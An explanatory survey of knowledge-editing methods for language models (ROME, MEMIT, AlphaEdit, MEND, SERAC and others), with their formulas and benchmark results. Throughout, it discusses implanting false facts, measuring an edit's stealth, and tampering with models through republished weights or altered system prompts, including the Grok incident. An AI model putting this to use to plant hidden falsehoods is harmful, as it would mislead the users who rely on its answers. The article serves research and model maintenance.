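# Knowledge Editing in Language Models: Correcting Errors and Implanting False Facts

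## What a knowledge edit is and what makes it a correction or a falsehood

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's answers about one chosen fact while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Researchers developed it to correct wrong and outdated answers without the expense of training a new model. But the same procedure can also replace a true answer with a false one, so researchers who study editing as maintenance share their methods with those who study it as a form of attack.

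### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of writing. The model picks up facts during training, without anyone entering them one by one, because they help it predict text. For example, it predicts better if its weights make "Seattle" likely after "The Space Needle is located in the city of". This example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an influential editing method called ROME. Researchers can test which facts a model holds by giving it fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Dante was born in ...", with no documents to consult. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this set-up under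 the heading of parametric memory.

A language model may not store a fact about the Space Needle in one place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents experiments showing that the same fact depends on different weights in different tasks. An edit that changes the answer to one kind of question might therefore leave the old answer to another kind unchanged.

Some of these facts go out of date. On 6 May 2025 the Bundestag elected Friedrich Merz to succeed Olaf Scholz as German chancellor (dpa, *Friedrich Merz is German Chancellor*, 2025). Models whose training data end before that day, such as Claude Opus 3 with its August 2023 cutoff (Anthropic, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*), could not have learned this. Newer models likewise miss newer events. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with data up to June, so it was already about two months out of date at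 release (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.1*, specification page).

Other wrong answers concern facts that never changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that would not change over time. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it when given the source passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. So a wrong answer is weak evidence that the right one is missing from the weights. This complicates the idea of a correction a little, because a better prompt or more time to reason would fix some errors, and an edit in those cases would overwrite a fact the model already had.

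Retraining a model for each error would be far too expensive. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training their 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3 Think, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models, only a tenth of its spending on research compute. Further training of a finished model costs much less, but earlier studies reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models learn new facts slowly this way and can start to hallucinate, or produce plausible inventions. An edit costs even less. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that MEMIT, a method that rewrites weights directly, needed almost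 170 seconds to change ten facts in a model of about seven billion parameters.

### The fact triple and the edit

Most work on editing writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). An edit keeps the subject and relation and swaps the object, which gives the notation (s, r, o → o′). Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use the German chancellor as their example, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, use a conspiracy theory about vaccines:

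- (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz → Friedrich Merz)
- (vaccines, contain, antigens → microchips)

The editor turns the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The chancellor of Germany is", and the method makes the new object the likely continuation. After the second edit, a model that used to answer "What do vaccines contain?" with "antigens" answers "microchips" instead.

Neither line refers to truth, and editing methods don't use it either. ROME, for instance, searches for a change that makes o′ probable after the prompt, with a penalty for disturbing the model's general description of the subject. No term depends on whether o′ is true. The usual tests even measure how well a method replaces true facts with false ones. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact test set from 21,919 deliberately false statements, and they count an edit as a success when the false object becomes more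 probable than the true one. They used false statements because earlier tests often proposed changes to which the model already assigned high probability, which made editing look easier than it was.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) complain in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that almost all evaluations turn true answers into false ones and so reveal little about fixing errors. They also cite an earlier finding that injecting falsehoods was easier than correcting mistakes. If that holds up, the two kinds of edit differ in difficulty even though they have the same form.

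The difference between the chancellor edit and the vaccine edit lies outside the model. It is partly a matter of fact, since Merz is chancellor and vaccines do not contain microchips. An edit that replaces a false or outdated answer with a true one is a correction, and an edit that makes the model assert something untrue is an implanted falsehood, whatever the editor intended. The editor's purpose determines whether a falsehood is an attack, an experiment or a mistake. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit arrives without a source, evidence or conversational context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask where the claim came from, but a model whose weights have changed cannot. The standard tests also do not distinguish updates the model should accept from updates it should resist.

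### Where the distinction gets difficult

An edit that is correct when it is made can later become false. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates editing with the prompt "The current British Prime Minister is" and the new answer Rishi Sunak. That was a correction for a model that still named Liz Truss, but Sunak left office in July 2024, so the same edit today would implant a falsehood. The Merz edit was still true on 29 November 2026, when Karnitschnig (2026), in *Germany's accidental chancellor*, wrote about him as the sitting chancellor, but it too will become false one day, even if the weights don't change. Part of the problem is that the triple has no slot for a date. "Chancellor of Germany in 2023" and "chancellor of Germany now" are different relations, and an editor who means to change the second can easily disturb the first.

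A disputed claim may have no right answer to edit towards. Hase and colleagues found that data used by editing researchers marks "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, although people disagree about what the sentence means. Another data set marks "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. In CounterFact, the only accepted profession for Tom Hanks is actor, while a Google search turned up thirteen. Hase and colleagues think a model should respond to disputed claims by saying that they have no clear truth value. That seems right, and it means that an edit forcing either answer would be neither a correction nor plainly a falsehood. The vaccine triple has a milder version of this problem, because vaccines contain many things and an edit from "antigens" to "water" would swap one true answer for another.

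A true edit can also make a model's answers about other subjects wrong. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in a model, two of the older methods they compared with ROME also changed the field of Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, to medicine. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning implanted every false statement, but afterwards the model assigned the right answer the higher probability for only 10.3% of neighbouring subjects, down from 83.0% before editing. With ROME, the figure was 78.9%. These edits were all false, but the methods work the same way whether or not the new statement is true, so there is little reason to expect true edits to affect other subjects less. If correcting the chancellor's name also led a model to name Merz as Germany's president, the same edit would have corrected one fact and implanted a falsehood. Judging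 an edit therefore requires checking the model's answers about other subjects too.

The last awkward case is a falsehood implanted for a good purpose. Safety researchers implant false facts to study how fully a model adopts them, and Hase and colleagues want editing tools tested on absurd updates, such as that the moon is made of cheese, because changing deep-seated facts is the hardest test. These are still implanted falsehoods by the definition used here, and someone who later downloads such a model gets the false answer without an explanation of why it was implanted.

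### How researchers score an edit

Five measures recur throughout the literature. The questions below suit a model that an editor has changed from Scholz to Merz.

| Measure | What it captures | Example question | Answer that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The new answer to the question used for the edit | Who is the chancellor of Germany? | Friedrich Merz |
| Generalization | The new answer when the wording changes | Who heads the German federal government? | Friedrich Merz |
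| Portability | Use of the new fact for related subjects and inferences | Which party does the German chancellor belong to? | The CDU (with Scholz it was the SPD) |
| Locality | Answers about other facts staying as they were | Who was chancellor of Germany in 2010? | Angela Merkel, as before |
| Stealth | How little the edit shows in ordinary use and on general benchmarks | A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. How long is the trip? | 2 hours 35 minutes, as before |

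The names are more stable than the tests behind them. For efficacy, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* requires the new object to be the model's top answer:

$$\arg\max_y P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = o'$$

CounterFact requires only that it beat the old one:

$$P(o' \mid \text{prompt}) > P(o \mid \text{prompt})$$

A model can pass the second test even when its most likely answer is some third answer, so 99% efficacy on one test is not comparable with 99% on the other.

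Papers differ even more in what they count as portability. Chen and colleagues test it on the vaccine edit by asking "What do immunizations contain?", where "immunizations" is nearly a synonym for "vaccines". *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a harder test. After an edit that changes the country where jazz began, the model must name the country that produced the genre played by the drummer Hamid Drake. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) counts aliases, causal relationships and reversed relations as portability.

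After a true edit, answers to follow-up questions can be checked against the facts, but after a false edit there are often no facts to check them against. Hase and colleagues ask, for example, whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and passed it off as rock if the moon were made of cheese. Nobody can mark an answer to that right or wrong, so a portability score for an implanted falsehood can only cover the consequences that the testers could agree on.

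Locality scores depend heavily on which other facts the tester picks. On zsRE, an older question-answering test set, Meng and colleagues found that every method scored within about a point of the unedited model, because the control questions covered a wide range of topics and edits tend to damage closely related facts. For CounterFact, they chose subjects that shared the edited fact's original object, and the scores differed widely between methods.

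Stealth overlaps with locality but concerns the whole model. Chen and colleagues measure it by how much an edit affects the model's general knowledge and reasoning, and a careful maintainer would run much the same check after a correction. Small side effects are desirable in a correction, but they make an attack harder to detect.

### Related techniques

Ordinary fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually to teach a skill, a style or a subject area. In *Position*, Youssef and colleagues compare typical requirements. Full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and changes every weight. LoRA, a lighter variant, takes hundreds and adds about 1% in new parameters. The editing method ROME takes one example and alters at most 1% of the existing weights. Ordinary fine-tuning differs from knowledge editing in its aim, but not always in its technique, since some editing methods are themselves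 fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues, for example, use single-layer fine-tuning to implant falsehoods.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A search step fetches documents when the question comes in, and the model answers from them, so a chatbot with web access can name Merz without an edit. In-context editing, where the editor writes the new fact into the prompt, is similar. The main difference is that the editor has picked a particular fact in advance.

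Unlearning aims to make a model stop giving an answer, such as someone's private details, so there is an o to remove but no o′ to install. Editing methods can also be used for this. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants text where a developer will collect it and train a model on it. The attacker needs no access to the finished model but has much less control than an editor over whether the model learns the false fact.

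### Who can edit which model

Anyone can edit an open-weight model, one whose parameters are available for anyone to download. Free software libraries package the main methods with worked examples, and Youssef and colleagues judge in *Position* that people with limited programming skill can use them. The editor can then republish the edited model, and every copy of it will contain the edit.

A closed model's weights stay with the company that runs it, so only the company's staff, or someone who breaks in, can rewrite them directly. Youssef and colleagues stress that such models have no guaranteed protection from their developers' own employees. Some developers, including OpenAI, have sold customers more limited access through hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies training examples and the company trains a separate version of the model on them. A customer could try to change a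 fact this way, but the change would reach only the people who use that version.

The remaining route is the prompt. Someone who can alter the text on its way to a hosted model can make an in-context edit without seeing the weights. So can whoever writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget, in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, reported the company's explanation that somebody had changed the prompt without authorization. The change was an instruction about a political topic rather than an edit to a single fact, but it affected answers to users across X. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of changes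 and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to an AFP report on Space Daily. An operator can undo such a change by restoring the old prompt, whereas an edited open-weight model stays edited on every machine that has a copy.

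## How editing methods change a stored fact

Many editing methods assume that, when a language model recalls a fact, part of the network receives a representation of the subject and returns a representation of what the model has learned about it. An editor can then change the fact by changing what that part returns for the subject. ROME does this for one fact with a single formula. Some later methods adapt the formula to thousands of facts, while others leave the original weights unchanged and keep the new fact in an added memory or in the prompt.

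### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them in two ways. Attention copies information from one token to another, so the vector at "Needle" can include information that the previous word was "Space". The multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately.

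Inside an MLP layer, a first matrix stretches the vector, typically to four times its length according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and a simple nonlinear function adjusts each entry. A second matrix then brings the vector back to its original length. If k is the stretched vector and W is the second matrix, the output v is

$$v = Wk = k_1 w_1 + k_2 w_2 + \dots$$

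where $w_i$ is the i-th column of W. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interpreted this sum as a memory lookup. Each number $k_i$ measures how well the text so far matches some pattern, and the column $w_i$ holds what the layer adds when the pattern is present.

For ROME, Meng and colleagues treat the whole vector k as a key, the whole vector v as a value, and W as a matrix that training has fitted to map many keys to their values. If the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values, then WK ≈ V. In the Space Needle example, k is the vector at the last token of the name, and v contains properties of the building, including its city. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that MLP layers in the middle of the model add up such properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the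 next word.

### Causal tracing and the choice of a layer

A large model has dozens of MLP layers, and ROME changes only one. To choose it, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they record every intermediate vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the correct answer, "Seattle", much less likely. In the third run, they add noise again but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information about the answer.

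They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) could complete correctly. On average, noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over ten neighbouring layers, recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. These results pointed to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. For individual facts, the decisive token can be a different one. In a prompt about Windows Media Player, it was the first word, "Windows".

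### Computing the new key and value

Once the layer is chosen, ROME needs a key for the subject, written k\*, and a value for the new fact, written v\*. To get k\*, the editor runs the model on 50 short random token sequences, each followed by the subject's name, records the vector that enters W at the name's last token, and averages these vectors. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

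Finding v\* takes an optimisation, during which the weights stay fixed. The editor replaces the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z and adjusts z by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly takes small steps towards a lower score. The score is

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o' \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{KL}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right)$$

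P stands for the original model's predictions and $P_z$ for its predictions with z in place. The new object is o′, say "Paris", p is the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and the $x_j$ are N random prefixes. The first term gets smaller as "Paris" becomes more likely. In the second term, p′ is the prompt "The Space Needle is a", and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. This term discourages changes to the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The vector with the lowest score becomes v\*.

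The key comes from the subject's name alone, and the relation enters only through v\*. Any question about the Space Needle, whether about its city, height or architect, will therefore draw on the new value at that layer, and only the second term of the score helps protect the other answers. A question that states the fact in reverse has a different subject and so a different key. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that altering both takes two edits.

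### The ROME update

The remaining task is to find a new matrix W′ that turns k\* into v\* and disturbs the stored keys as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*$$

The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, which implies that

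$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

where the superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. To include the constraint, they use a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown vector Λ that sets how hard the constraint pulls on the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^{*T}$$

Subtracting the equation for W from the equation for W′ removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is

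$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*T}, \quad \text{so} \quad W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k^*)^T$$

The requirement W′k\* = v\* then determines Λ, and the finished update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^T}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}$$

In the numerator, v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, which summarises the keys already in the store. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the layer maps k\* exactly to v\*. Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so the editor estimates C once from the keys produced by a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula doesn't contain the V from the original problem, so the editor doesn't need to know the stored values. The update is called rank-one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

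A store with only two dimensions shows what the formula does:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad C = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad k^* = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix},\quad v^* = \begin{bmatrix}0\\2\end{bmatrix}$$

Before the edit, W returns every key unchanged, so the gap is v\* − Wk\* = (0,2) − (1,0) = (−1,2). The inverse of C is [[1,−1],[−1,2]], which gives C⁻¹k\* = (1,−1) and a denominator of 1. The new matrix is therefore

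$$W' = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}-1\\2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

| Key | Value before | Value after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited subject | (1,0) | (0,2) | The edit works |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | Locality holds |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,−1) | Locality fails |

The edit changes the output for (0,1) but not for (1,1) because C is computed from the stored keys (1,0) and (1,1), which do not include (0,1). For any key k, the output changes by the gap (−1,2) times the dot product of (1,−1) and k. That dot product is 0 for (1,1) and −1 for (0,1). If C were the identity matrix instead, the same edit would leave the output for (0,1) unchanged and change the output for (1,1) to (0,3).

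In a real model, then, a subject is at risk if keys like its own have too little weight in the text sample. The example also protects (1,1) unusually well because it has only two stored keys in two dimensions. A real layer stores far more keys than it has dimensions, so the formula can only keep the total disturbance small, and the outputs for keys that resemble k\* will tend to change along with the output for k\*. This fits the CounterFact results, where edits mainly damage closely related subjects.

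### Does causal tracing predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that edits generalized best in the middle layers, where the traces also peaked. ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored, but the editing and tracing results were both averages over many facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact's trace predicts where the fact is easiest to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J stated correctly, then edited each one with ROME at nine layers. ROME and MEMIT edits succeed at layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger traces there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers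 the correlation was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the trace alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%.

Layer choice probably matters less than these percentages suggest. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation may come from failure at the last layer, which would leave little for the traces to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues judged edits by reworded prompts or neighbouring subjects, switched to GPT-2 XL, or used MEMIT or constrained fine-tuning. They also designed tasks closer to tracing itself, such as erasing a fact or making the model answer correctly when the subject in the prompt is noised. In these tasks, the traces explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

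An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that the edit overrides what the other layers contribute, since each layer only adds to a running total. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) supports this, finding that ROME and MEMIT edits suppress the old fact rather than erase it, by drawing attention in later layers. If this explanation is right, an edit's success at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

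Traces averaged over many facts have held up well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and again found that recall runs through early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) traced facts in Mamba, an architecture without attention, but tested ROME on three kinds of matrix across the layers instead of relying on the traces to choose where to edit. Tracing thus seems useful for finding the right token and a rough range of layers for a whole model, but almost useless for choosing the layer for one fact. Editing methods therefore use one fixed set of layers per model.

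### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with each other when there are many. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts in one go. It drops ROME's demand that the new key land exactly on the new value. Old and new pairs go into one least-squares problem, and the solution is the best compromise between them:

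$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Δ is the change to add to W, K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the difference between the wanted and current values for each new fact. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones.

In the two-dimensional example with C₀ = C, this formula moves the edited key's value from (1,0) to (0.5,1), halfway to the target of (0,2). Giving the new pair nine times the weight would move it 90% of the way, and ROME is the limit as that weight goes to infinity. The value for the key (1,1) does not change in any of these cases. This compromise is a problem when two edits concern the same subject. Edits about the chancellor of Germany and the president of Germany share the key for "Germany", and one key cannot produce two values, so the formula moves that key's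 value towards the average of the two targets.

MEMIT also spreads the change over a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), on the grounds that smaller changes do less harm. For each fact, it first computes the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then makes a change to layer 3 that is meant to close one sixth of the gap to that vector. Next, it runs the subjects through the altered model, measures the remaining gap, and changes layer 4 to close a fifth of it. It repeats this with a quarter at layer 5, and so on until layer 8, where it closes the rest. It measures the gap again each time because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it.

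To test MEMIT on true statements, Meng and colleagues used it to write 10,000 facts from zsRE into GPT-J. The edited model reached 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% generalization, and locality stayed about the same. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached 21.0% efficacy, below the unedited model's 26.4%.

### AlphaEdit: changes that avoid the stored keys

MEMIT lets the old facts move a little in exchange for the new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule this out by allowing only changes that have no effect on the old keys. Such changes exist if the old keys leave some directions unused. AlphaEdit collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and finds the directions in which they have almost no extent, known as the null space. From these it builds a projection matrix P, which removes everything else from a proposed change Δ. The result satisfies

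$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer returns the same values as before for all the sampled keys. With this protection in place, the method can fit the new facts without a term for the old ones:

$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. Apart from these two terms, the formula is MEMIT's with P inserted and C₀ removed.

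In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit could do nothing because the keys (1,0) and (1,1) already use both dimensions. Suppose there were a third dimension in which both stored keys were zero, and the subject's key was (1,0,1). AlphaEdit would then put the whole change into the matrix's third column, which doesn't affect the outputs for the stored keys. The method therefore depends on real layers having plenty of directions that the stored keys don't use. The eigenvalues that identify these directions are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the equality above an approximation.

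"AlphaEdit: Null-Space Constrained Knowledge Editing for Language Models" tested editing methods on Llama 3 8B, using 2,000 facts from CounterFact edited in batches. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. It also had the highest locality score of the methods, 67.9%, but the unedited model scored 89.5%. AlphaEdit's guarantee that edits preserve existing knowledge covers only the sampled keys, and a neighbouring subject may have a key that differs from all of them.

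Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and locality on the three original models. Results varied on newer models, with efficacy on CounterFact of 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B but 45.3% for Gemma-2 2B and 48.9% for Phi-3, where editing had barely changed the score. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the running total, which breaks the method's assumption that a change to W carries through in proportion. The cause is less certain for Phi-3, but the code, written for Llama-style models, may read the subject's key from the wrong place. Suresh and Hariharan also describe ROME and MEMIT as having no explicit protection for existing facts, but they omit C, the term that provides it, from both formulas.

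### Long runs of edits and the methods of 2026

Facts change one by one, so a maintainer will want to edit the same model repeatedly. In the reproduction study, AlphaEdit remained effective up to about 3,000 edits. By 5,000, efficacy had fallen to between 48% and 49% on all four models. This is about what guessing would score, since efficacy only measures whether the model ranks the new answer above the old one. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J's efficacy was back up to 97.8%, but Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation.

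*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., November 2026) offers an explanation for the decline. It expresses the main methods as a single objective with one weight on the new facts and another on the old. An infinite weight on the new facts gives ROME, an infinite weight on the old ones gives AlphaEdit, and MEMIT falls in between. The paper then derives how large the edited matrix can grow as single edits accumulate. If each edit is computed without accounting for earlier ones, as in ROME and the original MEMIT, the upper limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects the keys of earlier ones, as in AlphaEdit, the limit rises with the logarithm of that number. If all edits are made in one batch, the limit stays constant.

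Their remedy is an update for single edits that produces exactly the same matrix as one big batch. The editor keeps the original weights and a running total of the keys so far, and uses both to correct earlier changes as each new fact arrives. The match is exact only when one layer changes or when each layer has its own independent targets, so it is not exact for MEMIT, whose layers depend on each other. Even so, after 10,000 single edits from CounterFact, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer 91.3% of the time, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after 1,000 edits. However, generalization was only 49.0% and locality 8.8%. Both were already low after 1,000 edits (54.4% and 11.3%), so the accumulation of edits was not the main cause.

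Other recent methods adjust particular steps of the same procedure. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) makes the target changes sparse (mostly zeros) so that edits overlap less. *AnyEdit++* (2026) handles new facts that take a long passage to state. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that even single-fact edits in masked diffusion models worked for one-token answers but got worse as answers grew longer, because the model passes through partly filled-in answers that the optimisation of v\* did not cover. Including these partial answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) observes that most follow-up work builds on ROME and MEMIT and has inherited their engineering choices as well as their formulas.

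### MEND: a second network that writes the update

Fine-tuning can change a fact even if the editor doesn't know where the model stores it. The editor computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the new answer more likely, and takes some steps in that direction. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) does this with many generated documents written as if the new fact were true. With a single example, however, the model tends to tie the new answer to the exact wording of the question and to change its answers to unrelated questions. To address this, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn the raw gradient into a more targeted update.

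The difficulty is size. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, and so does its gradient, which is far too much for a small network to take in. But for one token, the gradient is always the product of two vectors, the layer's input u and an error signal δ. MEND's network reads just these two vectors, 20,000 numbers in this case, and returns adjusted versions ũ and δ̃. The edit is

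$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^T$$

where α is a learned step size, and for several tokens the editor adds up the products.

The second network is trained on many example edits, such as changing the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to "Boris Johnson". Each round applies the network's update for one edit, then scores the edited model on whether it gives the new answer to a rewording, such as "Who is the UK PM?", and whether its predictions for an unrelated question stay the same. The round ends by adjusting the second network's weights to improve both scores. Training took less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and each edit afterwards needs only one gradient and one pass through the small network.

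MEND uses a collection of example edits to train a network to edit one particular model. Repeated edits appear to change the model beyond what the network learned to handle. After Fang and colleagues used MEND to apply 2,000 zsRE edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B, the model scored 0.9% on efficacy, compared with 37.0% before editing.

### Editors that add a memory

Another family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits separately. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which adds three components to the model. A cache stores the edits as plain text. A small network, the scope classifier, estimates the probability that a question falls under each cached edit. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, another small model, the counterfactual model, takes that edit and the question as input and answers in place of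 the original model. Otherwise the original model answers.

SERAC trains both small networks in advance on examples of questions that an edit should and should not affect. For example, an edit saying that Boris Johnson is the UK's prime minister should affect the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" SERAC doesn't need access to the original model's internals, so the same wrapper can serve several models. Edits also don't have to be fact triples. When a small dialogue model had called vaccines dangerous, Mitchell and colleagues gave it the edit "Topic: Vaccines Sentiment: Positive", and it began to describe them as a good thing. The drawbacks are that a small model writes the edited answers, and that any mistake by the classifier means the edit is either missed or applied where it doesn't belong.

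GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), places its memory at one layer inside the network. Each entry has a key (the layer's input for the edited prompt), a value, and a radius. When a new input falls within a key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. A new edit far from all existing entries gets its own entry, with a value found by fine-tuning. If the edit is near an entry with the same answer, GRACE expands that entry's radius. If the nearby entry has a different answer, GRACE adds a new entry and divides the space between the two. An edit generalizes to a reworded prompt only if the layer's input for that prompt falls within the radius.

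*WISE* (2024) argues that methods for making many successive edits can hardly achieve efficacy, generalization and locality together. It stores all edits in a side memory, which is a copy of part of an MLP layer, and leaves the original unchanged. A routing rule chooses between the copy and the original for each question. WISE also trains separate groups of edits in different parts of the copy, then merges them to reduce conflicts.

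The main advantage of these designs for a model's maintainers is that undoing an edit can be as simple as deleting an entry. They are less suited to planting a falsehood in a downloadable model, because the added component must be distributed with the weights and someone who inspects the package can see it.

### In-context editing

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) used the simplest form, with just the new fact before the question, and found it more flexible than MEMIT, since the fact need not fit a fixed structure of subject and relation. A more elaborate version, IKE, adds worked examples. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a frozen model plus an extended prompt:

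$$\mathcal{P}^* = \mathcal{P} + \langle d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n\rangle$$

$P$ is the ordinary prompt, and $d_1$ to $d_n$ are demonstrations that a search component picks from a pool. Some restate the new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show an unrelated question that keeps its old answer. The last two kinds help the model infer which questions the edit should affect.

In-context editing leaves the old fact in the weights, so the edit works only if the model follows the prompt over what it learned in training. The number of edits is also a limit. *EVEDIT* (2024) found that in-context editing beat the alternatives with few edits but fell behind a fine-tuning method when the prompt contained 59. Models have become much better at using long prompts since then, so the threshold is probably higher now. A search component that adds only the relevant edits to the prompt avoids most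 of this problem.

| Method | What it changes | What the editor needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix in one MLP layer | The weights, one fact triple, and C from sample text | A rank-one change in every copy of the edited weights |
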